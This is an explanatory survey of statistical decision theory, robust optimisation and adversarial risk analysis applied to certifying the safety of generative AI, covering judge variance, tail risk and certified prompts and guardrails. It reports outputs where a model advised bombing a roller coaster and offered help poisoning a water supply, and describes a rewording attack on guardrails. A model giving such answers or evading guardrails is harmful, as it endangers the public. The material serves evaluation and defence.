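# Statistical decision theory, robust optimisation and adversarial risk analysis in the safety evaluation of generative AI

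## Loss, risk, worst cases and attackers

Safety evaluation of generative AI measures how often, and how badly, a system that writes text or makes images does harm. Evaluators usually collect queries, run the system on them and count the failures. The count alone is not enough to decide whether to release the system, which of two versions to prefer, or how much to spend on protection against people who want it to fail. Three established theories address such decisions. Statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage developed in the mid-twentieth century, estimates the expected loss from each option. Robust optimisation finds the worst case within a stated set of possibilities. Adversarial risk analysis, a younger branch of Bayesian statistics, predicts what an intelligent opponent will do.

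Statistical decision theory, robust optimisation and adversarial risk analysis all work most easily on outcomes that can be expressed as numbers, such as a sum of money or a load on a beam. They are difficult to apply to language models mostly because these models produce sentences.

### A model as a distribution over text

A language model takes a query and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The program that runs the model draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

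p(answer | query) = p(token 1 | query) × p(token 2 | query, token 1) × …

Each query produces a probability distribution over texts, and the answer is one draw from it. A setting called temperature controls the spread of the draws. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token.

A test score can change because the evaluator happened to pick different queries, or because the model happened to give different answers to the same ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these two sources using the law of total variance. The total variance equals the variance of the queries' average scores plus the average variance of scores within each query. Take two equally common queries, one of which produces a failure 10% of the time and the other 50%. The overall failure rate is 0.3, and the variance of a single result is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Of that, 0.04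 comes from the difference between the queries and 0.17 from the sampling of answers. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same queries, the variance from sampling answers was typically larger, so an evaluator who averages several answers to each query can detect much smaller differences. Averaging answers does not remove the variance between queries, so even two models that answered every query deterministically could differ by two points on a hundred queries because of which queries happened to be chosen.

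A third source is the judge, which is the classifier, language model or person that rates how bad an answer is. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four language models as judges ten times on identical inputs, at temperature zero and with the model version fixed. Depending on the judge, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts still flipped from run to run. Ayyagari suspects the cause is how cloud servers batch and route requests, but did not isolate it. For the main judge in the experiment, the flips largely cancelled out in the averages, and the same models ranked highest in every run.

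Disagreement between judges does not cancel so readily. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at temperature 1, and with other judges 76% of the time. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, worked out what this does to a benchmark's mean score. With n queries, m answers to each, and K judges drawn from a panel of P,

variance of the mean = (query variance)/n + (answer variance)/(nm) + (residual variance)/(nmK) + (judge variance)/K × (P − K)/(P − 1).

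Every term except the last is divided by the number of queries. MT-Bench has 80 conversational queries, with answers scored from 1 to 10. On this benchmark, the estimates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 0.393 for queries, zero for answers, 0.830 for the residual and 0.427 for judges. With one answer per query and one judge, the first three terms add up to about 0.015 and the last is 0.427. Making the benchmark a hundred times as long would reduce the first three terms to about 0.00015 in total but would not change the judge term.

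The same thing happens with safety ratings. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges rate 141 answers to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score, and the wording of the judging prompt for less than 0.5%. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the judges disagreed on the borderline remainder, which is the part a safety evaluation is meant to assess. Messing projects that using three judges and three prompt wordings, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Repeating the same calls more times would add very little.

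### Loss, risk and the tail

Loss here is a score for how bad one output is, usually from 0 for harmless to 1 for the worst the scale allows. Risk summarises the loss over a population of queries and outputs, most often as the mean, also called the expected loss.

Two assistants can have the same mean loss but very different worst cases. Suppose that assistant A answers each of ten equally common queries slightly carelessly, with a loss of 0.1, while assistant B answers nine of them perfectly and the tenth disastrously, with a loss of 1. Both have a mean loss of 0.1. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Over the worst fifth, it is 0.1 for A and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for B; over the worst tenth, it is 0.1 for A and 1 for B. CVaR equals the mean when the fraction covers all cases and approaches the maximum loss as the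 fraction shrinks towards zero. Whoever uses CVaR must therefore choose a fraction, and a smaller one puts more emphasis on the worst cases.

The evaluator also has to define a "case". A third assistant might, on each of the ten queries, give a disastrous answer one time in ten and a perfect one otherwise. If the evaluator first averages over answers, each query has a loss of 0.1 and there is no bad tail. Over individual answers, the CVaR of the worst tenth is 1. Both figures are correct, but a user could learn only from the second that one answer in ten is disastrous.

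### From the queries tested to the queries met

Evaluators cannot run a model on every query its users will send, so they estimate risk from a sample. The estimate is informative only under an assumption about how the sample relates to the other queries.

The strongest of the usual assumptions is that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one comes from the same distribution and the ones already seen carry no information about the next. Real traffic can easily violate this assumption. For example, a person who wants a forbidden answer may send forty rewordings of one request within an hour, so forty failures from that hour are not independent pieces of evidence.

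Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than i.i.d. It requires only that every reordering of the sequence be equally probable. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but the examples in an exchangeable sequence can depend on each other. If an evaluator shuffles a log of 1,000 queries, 10 of which cause failures, and draws two without replacement, each draw on its own has a 10 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure. If the first does cause one, the chance for the second drops to 9 in 999. The draws are therefore dependent, but either order is equally probable. Exchangeability is enough for many methods that rely on a calibration set, meaning a set of scored examples from which the evaluator fixes a threshold or computes a bound before deployment, because a new query can then be treated as one more draw from the same shuffled log.

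Distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of inputs tested and the one met in deployment, violates both assumptions. For example, a company may test its assistant on billing questions, but as the assistant becomes popular, people begin to ask it about their medication. NIST, the American standards institute, draws a related distinction in its 2026 guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation. According to a summary in the trade publication ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. Medication questions are not similar to billing questions, so a narrow error bar around the benchmark score can be sound for benchmark accuracy without showing how well the assistant answers questions about medication.

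These shifts happen without anyone intending them, but an attacker causes one deliberately by searching for the queries on which the model does worst, and may begin the search only after the evaluator has finished testing. A random sample of past traffic, however large, is then poor evidence about the next query. The evaluator therefore replaces the sampling assumption with a threat model, which states what an attacker can see and change and what resources they have. For example, the attacker might be able to see the model's answers but not its internal weights, write the user's message but not the operator's instructions, and make up to a thousand attempts. A security claim based on this threat model does not cover an attacker who can make a million attempts.

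### Three rules for choosing, and what they leave open

Suppose an evaluator has listed the options, the possible states of the world, and the loss from each option in each state. Under the Bayes rule, she assigns each state a probability and chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. Under the minimax rule, she chooses the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Under the minimax-regret rule, she first calculates each option's regret in each state, which is its loss minus the loss of the best option for that state. She then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

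*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954) gives an example in which the choice of decision rule matters a great deal. A man owns a ladder that may be defective. His loss is 1 if he buys a new one, 10 if he uses the old one and it breaks, and −1 (a gain) if he uses the old one and it holds. Suppose he can also test the old ladder, and the test passes every sound ladder and one in a hundred defective ones (the error rate is not Savage's).

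| Option | Loss if defective | Loss if sound | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Use the old one untested | 10 | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| Use the old one only if it passes | 1.09 | −1 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Under the minimax rule, the man buys the new ladder whatever the test shows, because relying on any test that can miss a defect leaves the largest loss a little above 1. Savage found this absurd and held that the rule makes sense only when applied to regret, in which case the man relies on the test. (Savage called regret "loss", which has confused readers since, and called what is loss here "negative income".) Under the Bayes rule and without the test, the man uses the old ladder if he puts the chance of a defect below 2 in 11. A safety evaluation is a test of this kind, so someone who applies plain minimax and has a safe option, such as keeping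 the model off the market, may have no reason to run one.

Minimax regret can also lead to poor choices. Savage imagined an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Someone following the rule would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, although almost anyone would have thought the bet a bad one. Savage still considered the rule reasonable when the largest regret is small, and inexpensive observations can often make it small. In the preface of 1971, however, he counted minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

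This stems from a disagreement about probability. Wald, who brought the minimax rule into statistics, belonged to a school that considered the probability of a state of the world meaningless unless it was a long-run frequency, so he needed a way to decide without one. Savage held that a probability was one person's degree of belief, and that a consistent person always has one. Evaluators of language models face the same problem. They can estimate how often a given query leads to a failure by running it repeatedly, but they have no such repeated trials for estimating the probability that someone will discover a new way round the safeguards next spring.

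Robust optimisation is in effect a compromise. The analyst still plans for the worst case, but only within a set she chooses, such as all loads up to a certain weight or, where probabilities are uncertain, an ambiguity set of distributions. The result depends heavily on the size of the set. If it is too small, it excludes the case that later occurs, and if it is too large, she cannot trust any test, just as when the worst case is unrestricted.

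Neither approach accounts for why a bad case would occur. If someone is planning it, the analyst can try to forecast the plan. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) gave this approach its name in the statistical literature. As Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, the analyst works through the decision from the opponent's point of view. She does not know the opponent's goals, resources and beliefs, so she gives each of them a probability distribution. This yields a distribution over the opponent's actions, which she uses to choose her own best action. Game theory addresses similar problems but usually assumes common knowledge. Banks and colleagues object that its solutions tend to be pessimistic and expensive, because they presume an opponent who always does the most damaging thing possible. Many opponents make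 less effort than that. The weakness of adversarial risk analysis is that the analyst may misjudge the opponent. Banks and colleagues give the example of an employee who bases a request for a raise on what he thinks the boss values, and so makes the wrong request if he has misjudged the boss.

### Outcomes that no one can list

Engineers often bring frequencies and losses together in a single sum. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the standard form. For every adverse event i, let fᵢ be its expected number of occurrences per year and cᵢ the consequence of one occurrence. The total risk per year is

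R = Σ fᵢ cᵢ.

If a chatbot leaks a customer's details twice a year at a cost of $50,000 each time, and libels somebody once in ten years at a cost of $1 million, then R = 2 × 50,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = $200,000 a year. The arithmetic is simple, but the list of events must be complete, because an event that nobody thought of enters the sum as zero. Gutfraind and Bier connect this requirement with Savage's idea of a "small world", and think it cannot be met for systems built on language models.

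Savage's own condition was more demanding. His theory is for worlds small enough that a person can decide once, on a policy that covers every contingency. He compared this to the proverb "look before you leap", and thought it "utterly ridiculous" to carry the advice to its logical end, since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why the restriction matters. Savage's axioms require a person's judgments to be consistent with one another, but do not guarantee that they are accurate. To make them consistent, she has to consider the possible future discoveries in advance, work out what she would believe after each, and revise her first impressions until everything fits together. She cannot do this in a large world, and when something she never considered turns up, it may be rational for her to start again instead of updating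 by formula.

Free text is a large world, with too many possible answers to score one by one. A vocabulary of 100,000 (10⁵) tokens allows (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of exactly 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. A judge that had scored a trillion answers a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10³⁰. Most of the 10⁵⁰⁰ strings are gibberish with negligible probability, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ answers would remain.

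Every method that puts numbers on the harm in free text begins by reducing the text to a score. The judge sorts the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible strings into a few classes, perhaps only "harmful" and "harmless", and the analyst then works with those classes. Savage built his small worlds in the same way, by dividing a large world into pieces and treating each piece as a single state. In one of his examples, a man chooses between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars. The small world treats each as a certain outcome, although its worth depends on whether he gets his holiday in the sun, whether someone in the family falls ill, and what happens to inflation. Assigning a loss of 0.2 to a paragraph of chemistry likewise treats the harm as certain, although it depends on who reads the paragraph and what else that person knows. Savage could give no general criteria for choosing a small world and thought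 it a matter of judgment and experience, as it is for whoever writes a judge's instructions.

Adding more judges solves only part of this problem. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, an error that the whole panel shares becomes part of the panel's mean, so comparing the judges with each other cannot reveal it. For example, if every judge marks polite refusals as safe, including those that go on to give the instructions anyway, the judges will agree even where they are wrong. A proof that the mean loss stays below 0.05 then applies only to the judges' scores, and Messing states explicitly that only outside evidence, such as answers labelled by people, can show whether those scores are right.

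## Choosing a system prompt with a bound on its risk

A company that deploys a language model usually writes a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before every user's query. Small changes in wording can change the answers unpredictably, so companies tend to try several versions and keep the one with the best average score. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill et al., 2024) introduced an early method for choosing a prompt with a proven bound on its risk. The company first finds the prompts whose risk is demonstrably acceptable, then picks the most useful of them.

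### From candidates to a short list

The operator starts with a fixed set of candidate prompts and a calibration set of queries from the traffic she expects. She runs the model on every query under every prompt, and a judge gives each answer a loss between 0 and 1. For each prompt she then computes an upper bound on the risk, which lies somewhat above the observed risk to allow for the luck of the sample. She keeps the prompts whose bound is below a target α. The guarantee is

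P(every prompt on the list has a true risk of at most α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability refers to the draw of the calibration set. With δ = 0.05, at most one calibration set in twenty would list a prompt that does not belong. The guarantee covers the whole list at once, so the operator can choose from it by any other criterion, such as helpfulness, and can measure that criterion on the same data.

Zollo and colleagues illustrate this with a company that can combine any of five instructions with any of five sample exchanges, which makes 25 possible prompts. The company wants to be 95% sure that at least 92.5% of answers have a toxicity score below 0.05. If no prompt passes, the company has to improve the model or its prompts before it can make the claim. The method uses only the model's answers, so it also works on a model rented from a provider, as long as the provider does not change the model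 unannounced and the temperature stays the same.

### The price of testing many prompts

For the mean loss, Zollo and colleagues use a procedure from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. It presumes that every candidate's risk is too high, and certifies only those whose results would be very improbable if that were so. The simplest way to measure the improbability is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent losses between 0 and 1, the chance that the sample mean falls below the true mean by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives the margin that the operator must add to the observed mean:

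ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996/2,000), or about 0.039. A prompt with an observed mean loss of 0.05 therefore has an upper bound of 0.089, and passes if the target is 0.10.

This holds for one prompt chosen in advance. With 25 prompts, any of 25 bounds could fail, and a prompt whose loss happens to be low in the sample is especially likely to pass. If each bound failed 5% of the time, independently, at least one would fail for 72% of calibration sets. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, so each bound is allowed a failure probability of only 0.05/25 = 0.002. The margin grows to √(6.215/2,000), or about 0.056, and the prompt with an observed loss of 0.05 now has a bound of 0.106 and fails. The correction is valid however the bounds depend on one another, which matters here because all the prompts are tested on the same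 queries.

The required margin grows slowly with the number of candidate prompts. A thousand prompts would need a margin of 0.070. Alternatively, the operator can collect more data. With about 2,075 examples, 25 prompts need the same margin as one prompt with 1,000 examples.

Using a sharper inequality often helps more than shortening the list of candidates. Losses between 0 and 1 with a mean near 0 cannot vary much, but Hoeffding's bound does not use this fact. *Learn then Test* combines it with Bentkus's inequality, which does. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives the Hoeffding p-value as exp(−2n(α − observed risk)²). In the example, this is exp(−5) = 0.0067, which is above the required 0.002. The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value for the same data is below one in ten million.

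Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the correction. The operator ranks the candidates before seeing the calibration data, tests each in turn at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. This works well for a threshold, because stricter settings are usually safer. Prompts have no such natural order, so she would need separate data to rank them.

### Bounding quantiles and the tail

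The company's toxicity target concerns a quantile, also called value at risk, which is the loss that 92.5% of answers do not exceed. For a single quantile, the operator can count the answers that score above 0.05. If a sample of 1,000 answers mirrored the population exactly, up to 75 could do so. Allowing for chance with an exact binomial calculation lowers that limit to about 61 when there is one prompt and about 51 when there are 25.

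Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, bound the whole loss distribution instead. They sort the observed losses and, for each one, compute a lower bound on the share of the population whose loss is no higher. All these bounds hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. They then assume the worst about any unaccounted share, placing it at the next higher observed loss or, beyond the largest one, at the maximum possible loss. The resulting distribution gives the operator bounds on any quantile, the mean and CVaR, and she can switch between these measures after seeing the data.

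This pessimism loosens the bound on CVaR most, because the sample has few observations in the tail and the unseen part counts as the maximum loss. In an object-recognition experiment by Snell and colleagues, the best bound on the mean was 0.055, and the actual mean was 0.048. The best bound on CVaR was 0.419, about twice the actual value of 0.207.

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter bound. The n calibration losses divide the scale into n + 1 intervals, and if calibration and future losses are i.i.d., every way of allocating the future losses to those intervals is equally probable. The method draws many such allocations at random, gives each future loss the highest value in its interval, and sets the bound at the level that the resulting risk stays below in a share 1 − δ of the draws. On Reddit comments labelled for emotion, with 200 calibration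 examples, this cut the average gap between the target and achieved CVaR from 0.336 to 0.139. A rival method that relies on large-sample theory missed its target too often at this sample size.

### Code, chat and medical questions

Zollo and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of task. In the simplest, a 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama wrote short Python programs under a single system prompt. The loss was 0 if at least one of ten attempts passed all the tests for a task and 1 otherwise. Over 100 trials with 500 calibration tasks each, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound stayed close to the error rate on the remaining tasks and was tighter than Hoeffding's bound alone. With only one prompt, the bound requires no data beyond what the developers would have collected anyway.

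The chat experiment resembles the 25-prompt illustration, but with 20 prompts and 3,500 calibration queries. Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, answered the queries. One program, Detoxify, scored the answers for toxicity, and another scored them for helpfulness. The most helpful prompt exceeded the toxicity limit on fresh test queries, while the most helpful certified prompt stayed within it. A human reader would see little difference between the two prompts. The first told the model to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the second to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. With the first prompt, the answer at the 92.5% point of the toxicity scale advised a user to sabotage a roller coaster with a bomb. The model refused the same request when given the second prompt.

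Even so, the certified quantity was Detoxify's score, which measures such things as threats, insults and obscenity in the answer, regardless of the question. In an exchange reproduced in the paper's appendix, a user asks for the best way to poison a large water supply, and the model offers to help and asks what kind of poisoning the user has in mind. Detoxify would probably rate this reply as non-toxic because it is polite.

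In the medical experiment, Falcon 40B summarised patients' questions for doctors. Each summary's loss depended on how much its wording overlapped with that of a summary written by a person. The target was a Gini coefficient of at most 0.33. This coefficient measures how unequally the loss is spread, and it is 0 when every summary has the same loss and approaches 1 when a few summaries account for nearly all of it. With 500 calibration questions, the best certified prompt spread the loss more evenly than the prompt with the highest average quality, but its own average quality was lower. A bound on the Gini coefficient needs to be paired with a bound on the mean loss, since a model that summarises every question equally badly also has a coefficient of 0.

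Some models are too weak for any of this to help. When Llama 2 summarised news articles, its losses were about 0.80 to 0.85, and the bounds, especially those on the tail, were so close to the maximum of 1 that they were barely informative.

### When the queries change

All these bounds require calibration queries that are i.i.d. with the queries in deployment. Zollo and colleagues relax this requirement for covariate shift, a distribution shift in which the mix of queries changes but the distribution of losses for any given query does not. Their example is a hospital that has another hospital's scored summaries but only unscored notes of its own.

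The method reweights the old data to resemble the new. Suppose flu accounts for 10% of the old notes and 30% of the new ones. Flu notes are then three times as common as before, and other notes are 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 times as common. The analyst keeps every old flu note and a random 26% (0.78/3) of the others. This leaves about 333 of 1,000 old notes, 30% of them about flu, and she computes the bound from those. The smaller sample alone raises the Hoeffding margin for one prompt from 0.039 to 0.067. In practice she does not know the ratios, so she trains a classifier to tell old notes from new ones, derives a range for each ratio, and loosens the bound further to cover the uncertainty.

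The analyst therefore needs a sample of the new queries, but not their scores. Zollo and colleagues tested the method with 40,000 scored queries from ordinary conversations and 38,961 unscored ones from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. The bound on median toxicity from the ordinary queries was 0.00078, slightly below the actual 0.00083 on the red-team queries, so it did not hold. The adjusted bound was 0.01541, which was valid but about 19 times the actual value. A bound on the median also does not limit how toxic the worse half of the answers can be, and that half is where an evaluator would expect to find any harmful answers the red team provoked.

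### Searching for prompts and routing between models

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to guardrails, here language models that read an input or output and decide whether to block it. The aim is to let through as much harmless text as possible while keeping the risk, which is the share of attacks that the guardrail misses, below the target. The paper's first procedure has a language model write 20 prompts from training data and then certifies them with a Bonferroni correction. It found no certifiable prompt in four of twelve settings.

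Part of the reason is the sample size. One of the datasets had 149 attacks for certification. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.10, a prompt could miss at most 5 of them, or 3.4%, and still be certified as having a miss rate below 10%.

The other reason is that the 20 prompts may not include a good one. The second procedure, CRISP, therefore uses the certification results to guide the rewriting. This would normally invalidate the guarantee, because prompts rewritten to do well on the calibration set could overfit to it. CRISP avoids this by releasing only coarse information about the results and stopping when a fixed budget of disclosures runs out. It certified a prompt in all twelve settings. When Jawad and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of one dataset with a target of 0.20, CRISP certified a prompt in 49, and all 49 stayed below the target on test data. Their average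 miss rate was 0.09, so the procedure was safer than required and probably blocked more harmless text than necessary.

Other work calibrates a threshold around the model and leaves the prompt alone. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, divide the work between a primary model, which is cheap or especially helpful, and a more cautious guardian, which can be another model or a person. The primary model scores the possible answers. If its favourite leads by more than a threshold λ, the system gives that answer. Otherwise the guardian chooses among the answers within λ of the top. Overman and Bayati set λ by conformal risk control, taking the smallest value for which

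n/(n + 1) × (mean calibration loss) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

On 684 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 nano alone scored 56% and GPT-4.1, the guardian, scored 83%. With a permitted loss of ten percentage points, the combination scored 77% at about two-thirds of the guardian's cost. Splitting the questions randomly between the two models at the same cost scored three points lower. A second experiment used pairs of replies in which the more helpful one was less safe, and the average excess severity stayed within every budget. The guardian there was a rule that looked up human severity labels, which a deployed system would not have. In both experiments the system chose from a short list of answers, and Overman and Bayati note that free text would need a specially designed loss function.

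Conformal risk control also gives a weaker guarantee than *Learn then Test*. With 400 calibration questions and α = 0.10, its formula allows 39 errors, while an exact binomial bound at 95% confidence allows 29. This is because conformal risk control bounds the expected loss averaged over all possible calibration sets. Some of those sets produce a threshold whose true risk is above 0.10, offset by others whose risk is below it. *Learn then Test* bounds the risk of the particular system the operator will run, with confidence 1 − δ. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for a related method and suggests that *Learn then Test* may be preferable for a fixed deployment.

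*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the instability of the threshold itself. Their system releases an answer only if its score is high enough. To set the threshold, they split the calibration set into G batches and either resample each batch many times or average its losses with random weights. In their tests, the random weights gave the most stable thresholds. The safety term in the formula becomes 1/(G + 1), so a target of 0.01 needs at least 99 batches, however many examples each contains. With a target of 0.20, factual errors were 86% less severe in released answers than in withheld ones when the score measured agreement among several answers, and 46.5% less severe when the score came from a language-model judge. With a fixed threshold on the judge's score, the difference was 9%. A system could do well on this comparison while releasing very few answers.

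### One user, one attacker

A chatbot that meets the 92.5% target and gives 100,000 answers a day may give 7,500 that exceed the toxicity limit. The target does not restrict how far they exceed it, since scores of 0.06 and 1 count the same. It also does not restrict who receives them, so all 7,500 could go to people who write in one dialect. Zollo and colleagues state that their guarantees do not extend to individuals. Their method can bound the difference in median loss between groups, but only if the operator knows which group each query comes from.

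The guarantee also does not cover an attacker who searches for the worst queries, because a query that makes up one millionth of ordinary traffic adds almost nothing to the certified risk, however bad the answer. Red-team data helps only to the extent that future attackers resemble the red team, and Zollo and colleagues point out that a truly adversarial distribution is not easy to anticipate.

Jawad and colleagues tested their guardrails against a simple attack of this kind, which rewords a malicious text up to 100 times and succeeds if one version gets through. Two guardrails with prompts from ordinary optimisers each let through 80% of 30 malicious texts, one within 40 attempts and the other within 100. The CRISP prompt with a 10% target let through at most 7%. Jawad and colleagues stress that their certificate does not cover repeated attempts, so this is an experimental result about one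 attack. However, in the main test with the same dataset and judge, the CRISP prompt for that target blocked 42% of harmless texts.

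## Certifying structured answers by letting the model abstain

A guardrail with a low miss rate blocks some harmless text, and a question-answering system can make a similar trade by withholding its least reliable answers. Kotte (2026) studied this trade in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, using structured tasks, where a program can check each output against a known answer. The tasks were finding names in a text, extracting fields into JSON (a standard data format), answering short factual questions, and choosing among listed options.

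### Releasing only the answers that score well

Each answer in the calibration set has a loss and a reliability score. For short questions and multiple choice, the loss is 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. For extraction, it is 1 minus the F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented items. If a sentence contains three names and the model finds two and adds a false one, F1 is 2/3 and the loss is 1/3. The reliability score must be computable without knowing the right answer. The best general-purpose score in Kotte's tests was self-consistency, the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the model's main answer.

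The system releases an answer if its score is at least λ and otherwise abstains. The risk is now the mean loss of the released answers only. To choose λ, Kotte tests thresholds in order, as in *Learn then Test*, starting with the strictest that releases at least 20 calibration answers. A threshold passes if an upper bound on the risk of its released answers is at most the target α. The scan stops at the first failure, and the system uses the lowest threshold that passed.

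The fixed order makes a Bonferroni correction unnecessary. The scan can certify an unsafe threshold only if it first passes the strictest unsafe one, which happens with probability at most δ. Kotte calls the procedure conformal risk control, but its guarantee is the stronger *Learn then Test* kind and requires i.i.d. data.

### The abstention floor

Some targets are out of reach unless the system withholds a large share of its answers, and a short calculation shows how large. Let μ be the base risk, meaning the mean loss if the system answered everything, and let p be the share of answers it releases. If the released answers meet the target, they contribute at most αp to μ. The withheld answers contribute at most 1 − p, because no loss exceeds 1. So

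μ ≤ αp + (1 − p),

and rearranging gives

abstention = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a base risk of 0.24 when finding names in news articles. To meet a target of 0.10, it must abstain on at least 0.14/0.90 = 15.6% of inputs. For example, 1,000 answers would have a total loss of 240. Withholding 156 complete failures, each with a loss of 1, leaves a loss of 84 over 844 answers, which is just under 10%. A sharper inequality or a larger calibration set cannot lower this minimum abstention rate. For the 3-billion-parameter version, which had a base risk of 0.42, the minimum is 35.6%.

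A system reaches the floor only if there are enough complete failures and the score ranks them below everything else. Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that μ = 0.5, and the target is 0.25. The floor is one third, but even with a perfect score the system would have to withhold the worse half of its answers. If the score is unrelated to the loss, the released answers are as bad as the rest at any threshold, and the system must withhold everything. Kotte's scores fell between these extremes. Self-consistency ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 81% of the time on short factual questions but only 60% of the time on multiple-choice science questions, where scores based on token probabilities did no better than chance.

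An operator can estimate the floor from a labelled sample before calibration. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.1, she should subtract about 4.3 percentage points to allow for sampling error.

### Three tests of the same answers

Kotte compared three ways to decide whether a threshold passes. The Hoeffding margin depends only on n, the number of released calibration answers. The empirical Bernstein margin also uses their sample variance σ̂²:

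√(2σ̂² ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

With 360 answers and δ = 0.1, the Hoeffding margin is 0.065. The Bernstein margin is 0.030 if the variance is 0.007, the average for the JSON task. If the variance is 0.24, as for the science questions, the Bernstein margin is 0.083, which is larger than Hoeffding's because of the second term in the Bernstein bound.

The third test treats the calibration answers as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that losses will average less than α. Each answer multiplies the wealth by 1 + κ(α − loss), where the stake κ lies between 0 and 0.5 and depends only on earlier losses. If the true risk is α or higher, the bets are at best fair, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Reaching 1/δ is therefore good evidence that the risk is below α. With α = 0.10 and the highest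 stake, a perfect answer multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a complete failure multiplies it by 0.55, so it takes about twelve perfect answers to make up for one complete failure. Since the order of the answers affects the stakes, Kotte uses 22 orderings and takes the lowest final wealth.

If every released answer is perfect, the Hoeffding bound needs 150 of them to certify a risk of at most 0.10 with δ = 0.1, the Bernstein bound needs 71 and the betting test needs 49.

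Kotte applied the tests to 716 configurations, each combining a model, a dataset, a score and a target of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20. The six models had 3 to 72 billion parameters. The floors below are for a target of 0.10.

| Task | Average base risk | Floor | Configurations | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 0.46 | 40% | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Short questions | 0.62 | 58% | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
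| Multiple choice | 0.42 | 36% | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| JSON extraction | 0.03 | 0% | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| All | | | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |

Most of the certificates were for the JSON task, where the models made so few errors that they rarely needed to abstain. Kotte also notes that the JSON examples came from templates, which may have made them unusually regular. On the other tasks, even the betting test certified only 8 of 628 configurations.

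Kotte attributes this to the floor, but the floor alone cannot explain it, since a system that must withhold 58% of its answers can still release 42%. Weak scores are part of the reason, and the order of testing may be another. At a target of 0.10, the Hoeffding bound cannot certify fewer than 150 answers, so if the strictest threshold releases between 20 and 149, the scan stops there, even if a lower threshold would have passed.

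None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the test data. Over five random splits, the only failure was among the betting test's 409 certificates. Since δ = 0.1 allows up to one in ten to fail, all three tests are stricter than necessary. The Hoeffding–Bentkus test, which needs only 22 perfect answers in the example above, certified 94 configurations and failed in 6 of 479 cases over the five splits. Kotte leaves it out of the main results to preserve the record of no violations on the first split, but an operator who accepts a 10% chance of failure has little reason to prefer the weaker tests.

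Looser targets allow more configurations to be certified, but they also permit a higher risk. At a target of 0.40, the best test certified 28% of configurations for name-finding, 13% for short questions and 19% for multiple choice. Bernstein also lost its advantage over Hoeffding at this target, because the variance among the released answers was higher. A better model helps more than a looser target because it lowers the base risk, and most of the models tested were small ones from 2024.

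### When the questions change

To test the guarantee under distribution shift, Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. The name-finding tests went from news articles to social media or Wikipedia, and the question-answering tests went from trivia to Google searches. The target risk was 0.10, and the base risk on the new data was between 0.40 and 0.84. The fixed thresholds violated the target in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two the system released almost nothing.

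Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, is meant for such cases. After every step t, it changes the error level αₜ that the system uses to set its next threshold:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

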